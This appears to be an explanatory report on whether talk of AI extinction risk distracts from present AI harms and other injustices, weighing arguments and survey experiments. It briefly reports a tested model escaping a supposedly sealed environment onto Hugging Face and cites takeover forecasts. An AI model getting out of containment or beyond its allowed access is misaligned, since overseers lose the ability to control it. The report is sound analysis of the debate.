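# Whether concern about AI risk competes with concern about other injustices, and what individual researchers can do about both

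## What is being compared, and what it means for concerns to compete

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people, and many researchers think future systems could cause a catastrophe. Hundreds of millions of people also live in extreme poverty, and some governments torture and kill their own citizens, for reasons that have little to do with AI. People disagree about how a society, a foundation or a single person should divide concern among these problems. They disagree partly about the moral question of which wrongs should come first, and partly about the factual question of whether concern about one problem takes anything away from the others. People often don't examine the factual question closely enough.

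### Three objects of concern

Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as misinformation, discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and use in weapons. For example, chatbots sometimes produce violent or abusive text, and companies pay people to read and filter it. Some of these workers develop post-traumatic stress disorder. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) lists these workers among the people AI already hurts, along with artists whose work companies take for profit and immigrants who face "digital border walls".

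Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk, a narrower category, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A cyberattack that left a large country without electricity for months would be a catastrophe, but it would leave humanity's prospects mostly intact. The usual example of an existential risk from AI is loss of control. The basic argument, which Häggström (2024) gave in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, is that people could fairly soon build a machine far better than any human at whatever taking over the world requires, and that the machine may come to pursue goals at the expense of human welfare unless its makers take great care in setting them.

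In this report, "other injustices" means serious wrongs that do not depend on AI, such as extreme poverty, oppression and unlawful state violence. Some of these wrongs have no single culprit, as when a child dies of malaria because her family could not afford a mosquito net. Philosophers call this structural injustice, meaning harm that the normal workings of institutions and markets produce. "Other injustices" also includes wrongs with a clear culprit, such as a police officer beating a prisoner.

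This category sometimes overlaps with present AI harms. For example, a government that has persecuted a minority for decades may start using face recognition to find members of that minority. The persecution would continue without the software, but the software makes it easier and more thorough, so the case belongs partly to both categories.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" no longer sort them

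For years writers called present harms "near-term" and loss of control "long-term". The labels made some sense when most forecasts put very powerful AI decades away. Häggström noted that such forecasts were still usual in 2020 and 2021. By 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and he proposed dropping the terms.

Some experts have since shortened their forecasts further. In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public lecture series in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation two months before the lecture. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death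 for most people in the room, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Within a week he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, pointed out that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

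These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them as they could a measured accident rate. Even if they are wrong, they undermine the old labels, because they show that a well-informed person can fear a catastrophe sooner than many governments expect to finish a railway line.

"Near-term" is also misleading, because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observed in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They added that the terms carry a judgement, since "near-term" can make people who care about these harms sound short-sighted, while "long-term" can flatter people who apply it to themselves. The kind and size of a harm distinguish these concerns better than its timing does.

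The same change has made fear of AI catastrophe less dependent on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important consideration in our most important choices. Many people came to the subject through that view, but someone who expects a takeover within a few years can be alarmed even if they care only about people now alive. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford, makes the similar point that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but he has grown less keen to use it in public because it is a roundabout way to tell people that they and their families are in danger.

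### Five things that may be scarce

Writers differ about which resources two concerns might compete for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) described a struggle over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Roytburg and Miller (2025) listed talent, funding and attention in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Five resources are worth distinguishing: worry, attention, money, researchers' time, and room on the legislative agenda.

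Worry is a feeling, and it is not obvious that anyone has a fixed amount of it. The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that people who worry more about one threat come to worry less about others. Attention is what people read, watch, discuss and think about. The finite pool of attention hypothesis is that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, even if worry does not fall. For example, a man who spends his evenings reading about AI takeover may be as troubled by police violence as he ever was and still miss the news that his city council is about to vote on the issue.

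Money is the easiest of the five to count, and its total is not fixed, because donors can draw on savings and governments can raise taxes or borrow. The supply of researchers' time adjusts slowly. A specialist in discrimination law can't quickly become a specialist in the inner workings of neural networks, but students can choose either field, and a field that becomes famous may attract people who would otherwise have gone into banking. Legislatures have limited committee hours and votes, so a bill that loses its place may wait years for another, though one statute can address two problems at once.

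The five differ so much that evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, if a survey finds that worry about discrimination has held steady, that is little reason to think that grants for research on discrimination have held steady too.

### Opportunity cost and crowding out

The complaint that "this money should have gone elsewhere" can mean two things. It can be about opportunity cost, which is what a unit of time or money could have achieved in its best other use, and which every choice has. It can also be about crowding out, which happens when a rise in what one cause receives reduces what another receives. Saying that crowding out has happened is a claim about cause and effect, and it may be false.

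Suppose a donor gives $100 a month to a charity that hands out mosquito nets, then decides to give another $100 a month to a group that studies how to control advanced AI. Whatever else she does, the new money could have bought more nets. If she keeps her old gift and funds the new one by eating out less, the net charity has as much as before and nothing is crowded out. If she cancels the old gift to pay for the new one, the charity loses $100 and the crowding out is complete. If she cuts the old gift to $60, each new dollar crowds out 40 cents. She might also find that she likes giving and raise the old gift to $120, in which case giving to the new cause has increased her giving to the old one.

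It takes a comparison with what would otherwise have happened to find the rate:

crowding-out rate = (what the old cause would have received − what it did receive) ÷ what the new cause gained

The first term is the hard one to estimate because nobody observes it. Suppose the donor had been about to raise her gift for nets to $150, but left it at $100 because of the AI group. The rate is then 50%, even though the charity's income never dropped. If she had instead cut the gift because she lost her job, the charity's income would have fallen for a reason unrelated to AI. So a chart showing that one cause rose while another fell, or that both rose, can't settle whether one crowded out the other.

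The same logic applies to whole fields. Häggström imagined two neighbouring fields, A and B, which draw on a common pool of attention and resources. If the pool is fixed, B loses whatever A gains. But a surge of interest in A may persuade people that the whole subject matters, so the pool grows and B receives some of the growth. Suppose A has 40 units and B has 60, and after a scare about A they have 80 and 70. B's share has dropped from 60% to about 47%, and its researchers may well feel pushed aside, yet they have more to work with than before. Häggström concluded that one can't tell in advance whether a surge of interest in A will help or hurt B.

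Even when the new $100 crowds nothing out, there is still the question of how best to use it. The useful comparison is between marginal efforts, meaning the next hour or dollar added to a cause, rather than all the effort already spent on it. Another dollar may achieve little this year, even for an enormous cause. Since nobody knows exactly what a dollar will achieve, many people compare expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 1,000 lives saved. Whether one ought to prefer it to a project that is certain to save 900 is a moral question on which people disagree.

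### How AI ethics and AI safety came apart

Two research communities do most of the arguing about AI. AI safety formed around controlling very capable AI systems and avoiding catastrophe, and AI ethics around fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed AI. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clark and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge raised the possible "physical extinction of the human race" before AI safety was a field. In the mid-2010s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out this fear systematically, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned parts of it into technical problems that engineers could work on. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, had been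 growing stronger since 2013. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. AI ethics came out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and its two main conferences both began in 2018. These different origins led the two communities to explain failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for social systems that carry old inequities into new technology.

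In late 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, joked that the two communities "despise each other". The quarrel became public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Three days after it appeared, Gebru and colleagues replied that it addressed none of the harms already happening. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that in May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That same month the ethicist Wallach (2023), in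 *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles*, lamented that natural allies were "increasingly at each other's throats". Some people have since tried to bring the sides together, for instance through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. But Roytburg and Miller found that researchers still write papers mostly with others from their own community, and in 2026 people were still arguing over whether one side distracts from the other.

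Bristow and colleagues called the picture of two camps, AI safety and AI ethics, a caricature, because many people hold views from both. They still found differences between the two. AI safety researchers generally think uncontrollable AI is a real possibility, while AI ethics researchers tend to think its probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. AI safety researchers also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who now carry the heaviest burdens. Neither community exists to fight malaria or police brutality, so resolving their disagreements would not settle what either owes to people whose troubles have nothing to do with AI.

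### The main positions

Some people hold that one concern displaces another. The best-known version is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention or resources away from present AI harms. Others hold that the concerns are independent, so more effort on one has little effect on the others. A more hopeful view is that they support each other, for example through bridging problems, research problems whose solutions would help both AI safety and AI ethics. Still others accept that the concerns compete and argue that one should take priority, either because extinction would be worse than any present harm or because people who are suffering now have the stronger claim.

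A person can rank one danger above another without holding the last of these views. In a remark that Häggström quoted, Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and said in the same sentence that bias and discrimination need urgent action.

Displacement, independence and mutual support are empirical claims, and each could hold for a different resource. For example, stories about extinction from AI could take newspaper space from stories about biased hiring software, have no effect on donations to malaria charities, and at the same time make it easier to pass a law that addresses both kinds of AI risk.

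## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known version of the distraction argument is *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature's editors objected to the talk that followed for two reasons. First, they argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine makes governments race to own it, which brings technology firms more investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that a race to build AI weapons was already under way and could lead to a catastrophic war, a different kind of doomsday from the one people usually associate with AI. Second, they argued that the talk lets a small and uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

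### Who makes the argument now

The argument became prominent again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and written that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Both men received extensive coverage. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

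In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) gave two explanations of how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. The first was that predictions of doom or utopia always get more clicks than sober accounts do, while fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, theft of artists' work and political deepfakes still need legislation. The second was that doom stories can shift blame away from companies. His example was a model that got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing it in what should have been a sealed environment. Journalists widely reported that the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead blamed the company's poor security, pointing out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its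 engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet open.

Three weeks later, Ball added in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that interviewers rarely ask where the frightening numbers come from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." If Ball is right, talk of extinction makes the public somewhat less sceptical, as well as taking some press coverage away from present harms.

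Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the most sweeping version of the argument. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings carry a coded message that there will be a utopia if the good guys control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks companies intensified the warnings because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused executives of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent and of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

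Gebru also told Duran that in 2015 she had asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. If Musk cares only about dangers that could kill everyone, his concern about extinction displaces concern about a danger that would kill a great many people but spare the rest.

Unlike Gebru, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse. But he has a thousand other worries about things that are "already going to happen", such as AI's effect on jobs. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help their workers instead of replacing them. He fears that if all the panic is about AI killing everyone, there will be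 no room to talk about anything else.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, and says that work on them could in theory inform work on present harms. But it objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets, and above all to the way longtermists multiply a probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Even if the probability is only 1%, the product is larger than any harm confined to people alive today, so present harms never take priority. AlgorithmWatch also thinks this focus suits AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it causes extinction.

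Extinction risk can outweigh present harms in an expected-value calculation even if future generations are left out. A 10% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would far outweigh most present harms. So AlgorithmWatch's complaint that the calculation always favors one side still applies, though longtermism is not the only reason.

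The academic version of the argument extends furthest beyond AI. In *AI and the falling sky*, published in a journal of medical ethics, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argued that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats. They quoted the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's gibe at effective altruists: why pay for malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They were also uneasy about relying on AI companies for ethical guidance, because profiting from AI gives these companies a conflict of interest, a secondary interest that tends to bias their judgement about what should come first. They proposed a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside everything else.

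### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints like these into a formal argument so that they could test it. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they call for self-regulation;
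- it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.

The second premise is that talk that has these effects distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it detracts from work on present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported.

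One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. This is the kind of conflict of interest that Jecker and colleagues describe, and a reason to check the paper's reasoning closely. Its policy examples date from 2023 and 2024, and several are less convincing now.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the rise. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT excited investors and the rush of development then frightened people. This is plausible for 2023, but it overlooks an earlier way that fear could lead to investment. Gebru pointed out that some of the billionaires who fund AI have talked about their fear of it for as long as they have been involved. If a billionaire believes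 that someone will build dangerous AI and that he would be a safer owner than his rivals, fear gives him a reason to invest. Nobody knows how much of the money was invested for this reason, and it could fund work on present harms as well as further harmful products.

Gebru's account of 2026 is hard to test. She says that companies talked up the danger when they were about to sell shares, and that they now use it as an excuse not to sell them. Because her account fits either decision, neither one gives it much support.

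The claim that executives dominate policy looks stronger now than it did in 2024, although Swoboda and colleagues replied that academics, politicians and civil society figures had also signed the extinction statement. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that six days later President Trump and leading executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI attended. Executives agreeing to voluntary standards is close to what the critics had described.

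It is less clear that talk of extinction is why the AI executives were in the room. Swoboda and colleagues observed that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy discussions while playing down the risks of their products, so wealth and power may be enough to explain the AI executives' presence. Trump's remarks fit this explanation, since he praised the executives' brilliance, said "we have a very big lead", and compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Still, they were signing safety standards after three weeks of headlines about extinction, and it is hard to believe that the headlines had no influence. Whether people harmed by AI today are worse off as a result depends largely on whether legislators treat the voluntary standards as a substitute for law.

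Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence in 2024 that companies steered debate towards future risks, but at least one leading company now puts future dangers at the centre of what it tells the public. Their evidence included Google's chief executive publicly calling his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and taking it offline. They also cited a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which would make little sense if the company wanted to spread fear. However, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 warning that AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year.

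Asking whether existential-risk talk caused this is slightly odd, since Amodei's essay is itself an example of such talk. It is more useful to ask whether such talk does harm. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that existential-risk framing could distract people if it was abstract, concerned only systems that don't yet exist and played down current harms. Ball's Hugging Face example suggests that it can also distract when the incident is real and recent, if people discuss the model's behaviour and forget to ask whose lapse made the incident possible. But people who fear a takeover have at least as much reason as anyone else to want that question answered.

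As evidence that politicians prefer to address present problems, Swoboda and colleagues cited California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. Neither example still shows that preference, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a milder law on catastrophic risk that September. Two weeks later, Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots, which suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of problem in one session. Stronger evidence would require a count of many bills and some idea of what would have passed otherwise.

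### A simpler route to distraction

Swoboda and colleagues also doubted the second premise. They wrote that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that thinking about a very large risk may lead people to consider the many smaller ones that feed into it. They relied on data about searches and funding that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023. They conceded some trade-offs. Someone who worries about bias may want a developer to put its effort into removing prejudice and abuse from its training data, while someone who worries about takeover may think that this would do nothing to prevent one.

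The philosopher Huw Price had similarly asked Nature's editors why not care about both. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) granted that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose. He thought this was a reason for one community to study both kinds of risk, since specialists who ignore one another waste effort. That is sensible advice, but a newspaper editor would still have to choose what to put on the front page.

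The formal argument has a gap concerning front-page news coverage. Mollick's complaint is that people have only so much time to talk and will spend it on the most frightening subject. This complaint doesn't depend on investors, lobbyists or bills, so someone could refute all four effects without refuting it. The formal version also makes the critic's task harder than necessary, because it bundles the four effects together when any one of them could distract people if it were large enough.

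Neither Mollick nor Ball backed their claims about attention with a count of stories or broadcasts. Even a count would have to be compared with the coverage that present harms would otherwise have had. Perhaps *Newsnight* would have given Hinton's time to deepfakes, but it could just as well have given it to an unrelated story, such as train fares. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments on the related question of whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms.

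### Distraction, motive and whether the danger is real

People who make this argument often merge three claims: that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, that companies spread it for that purpose, and that the danger is not real. The editors of Nature compared the talk to "a magician's sleight of hand", which implies both that it distracts people and that the distraction is deliberate. Price took this as a slur on the scientists who were worried.

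Ball argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but he mostly doesn't claim that the distraction is deliberate. He thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and he credits the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe with the point that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Mollick believes both that the talk is a distraction and that the danger is real. A company could also intend a distraction and fail. Swoboda and colleagues thought this quite likely, because telling legislators that a product may kill everyone invites them to regulate it. Even if the danger were imaginary, the talk could do no harm, for instance if frightened legislators passed a law that also covered fraud.

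A selfish motive for warning about a danger also does not show that the danger is unreal. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, but some of its customers live in towns where burglary is common.

The fullest reply on motive comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejected as clearly false three cynical claims, that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention from near-term harms, or to get rules that only a few big companies could meet. One of his reasons was that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, and over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. Other people have given up a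 lot of money to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

Alexander's other main evidence was that Amodei discussed the risk that a superintelligence might destroy humanity in a long recorded debate in October 2013. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he could not have been trying to raise the value of their shares. Alexander added that such a plot would be incredibly stupid, which fits Swoboda and colleagues' point about inviting regulation.

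This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about how they use it now, because someone can hold a belief for years and still choose when to announce it and what to ask for. One of Alexander's own stories shows mixed motives within one company. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy adviser, suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Jecker and colleagues would add that some conflicts of interest influence people without their noticing. An executive might sincerely conclude that the safest policy is also one his company can accept.

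So it helps to look at what the companies ask for. Legum judged Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless", but they included employee-level access for outside evaluators and common limits on the pace of progress. Amodei has also called for government regulation. These requests are hard to reconcile with the accusation that companies want only to police themselves. They could fit the accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to bind it, but to show that, a critic would have to say which rules would shut out competitors or protect the company from existing law.

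The industry's members also probably do not share one intention. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reported that industry insiders and political groups were helping spread attacks on people who warn about AI, including the accusation that they work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. If parts of the industry are paying to spread alarm and other parts are promoting the backlash, the claim that "AI companies want us to be afraid" is at best true of some of them.

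Even if Alexander is right about everything, his evidence doesn't show that talk of extinction leaves attention to present harms unchanged, because it concerns why people speak, not what effect they have. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned, and he dominated the news as few chief executives could. If talk of extinction does distract people, sincerity may make the effect larger, since people tend to listen to someone who has given up money to speak.

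### The same complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction complain that attention to smaller harms delays action on the largest one. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* illustrates this complaint with a dispute over names. In its account, the people most afraid of AI first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", until groups with "concerns smaller than human extinction" adopted the term to borrow its scientific prestige. They switched to "AI alignment" and lost that term as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism", a name other groups were unlikely to adopt.

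Losing the name "safety" is annoying and may confuse legislators about what a safety bill is for, but it isn't evidence that anyone delayed a law or an experiment. As with the distraction argument, anyone making this complaint has to show that there was a delay and, in this case, that attention to present harms caused it.

Newsom's veto in 2024 is a better example, because he used other risks from AI as an argument against a law on catastrophe. One of his reasons was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could prove just as disruptive. He also said that the bill might burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation, and nobody outside his office can say which reason decided the veto. If it was concern about other risks, that concern delayed a law on catastrophic risk by about a year and probably weakened it.

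Companies can also exploit the argument that present harms should come first. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the existing problems of AI deserve our full attention and that he doubted many of the more futuristic predictions. He may well have meant it, but the argument is obviously useful to a company that dislikes a bill about future models. Talk about the future is similarly useful to companies that dislike liability for present harms.

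Price thinks the two mistakes are not equally bad. His principle is that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather might make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail, and seven people died. If the people who warn about AI are right and the world ignores them, eight billion could die. This is a strong reason not to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering, but a weaker reason to make present victims wait, because they are certain to lose something by waiting and the principle only covers which risks to take seriously.

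### Whether agreement about the risk would end the dispute

This dispute is partly a disagreement about probability. Someone who thinks a takeover has a negligible chance will see a front page about it as a waste, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will wonder why it isn't on every front page. Agreeing on a number would probably end their argument about distraction if the number were very low or very high. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend front pages about a risk that everyone knew to be zero.

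Mollick agrees that the risk deserves worry, but he thinks it gets too much attention. We can't learn from the probability of extinction whether talking about it draws attention away from present harms.

Timing matters as well as probability. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It added that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Two people can agree on a 10% risk but disagree about whether it falls in the next two years or the next fifty, or whether anything useful can be done about it this year. Some experts' forecast timelines have shortened a great deal since 2023, which strengthens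 the case for urgency for anyone who believes them.

People who agree on the size and timing of a risk may still disagree about how to respond to it. Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. If he and AlgorithmWatch agreed that the chance of extinction was one in a thousand, he would call for action because that is ten thousand times his limit. AlgorithmWatch would answer that the estimate is only a collection of personal judgements, since nobody can observe repeated trials of extinction, and that no sum of possible benefits elsewhere makes it acceptable to violate someone's basic rights today.

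Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes an objection that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. In an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. Waiting to act until a threat also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", she argued, implies that the earlier threats didn't matter until they reached that person. She is objecting to the delay, so someone who wants action this year on both extinction and biased software can fully accept her point. But someone who would let the software wait could agree with her on every forecast and still disagree about whose danger counts as an emergency.

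## Whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another

Mollick complains that talk of extinction uses up attention. Such talk might also change what people feel. Someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone might care less about a biased hiring program or a prisoner beaten by police. Researchers can test this by frightening people about one danger and then asking them about another.

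### Experiments with frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this with AI. In the first half of 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and let nobody take part twice. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance.

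Three groups of participants each read five headlines with the opening lines of their stories. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms that AI does now, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the groups' headlines differed in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

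Hoes and Gilardi asked up to three questions about each kind of harm: how likely respondents thought it that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm (capability), how likely the harm was to happen within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it did (impact). In the February experiment, they asked only the capability question. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and asked all three questions in June.

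The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on each rating, in points on the scale that respondents used.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
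| Capability, present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and by convention researchers take a value below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had done nothing, three or four of the tests would probably have come out below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values correct for this.

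The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on ratings of present harms were also positive, although only one of the six remained statistically significant after the correction. So if anything, reading about extinction made present harms seem more likely too.

The seventh effect counts somewhat against the paper's title. In May, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. This fits the distraction argument, since a deepfake may seem minor compared with the end of humanity. The June experiment instead found a rise of 0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. So a fall as large as the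 one in May looks unlikely among the Americans who took part in June, but a smaller one is still possible. The experiments also differed in that half of the May respondents were British, and each May respondent rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of harm, while the June respondents rated all of them.

In the body of the paper, Hoes and Gilardi wrote more cautiously that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fair description of these numbers. The phrase "do not distract" slightly overstates the result.

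Respondents also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of present harms, which is odd because extinction would be far worse. Perhaps a scale that stops at ten leaves too little room for a harm thousands of times larger than another. On the other two questions, respondents rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential risks and AI as clearly more capable of causing them, even when they had just read about extinction.

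In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked respondents how important they thought other societal issues were. This is the closest they came to measuring whether fear of AI makes people care less about poverty or police violence, but the article itself doesn't report the answers. Its published results are therefore evidence about whether one kind of AI harm distracts from another, but not about whether AI as a whole distracts from unrelated injustices.

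### What a few minutes of reading can't reveal

Each participant saw one set of headlines and answered questions straight away. A person who follows the news may see such headlines every day for months, and the effect could build up or wear off. The experiments also took place in 2024, before Christiano and others gave more specific warnings with much shorter timelines in late 2026.

A bigger problem is that the control group read nothing. Normally, a story about extinction often replaces another story, and readers miss what they would have learned from it, even if the warning doesn't change their existing worries. An experiment that compares reading headlines with reading nothing doesn't measure this loss.

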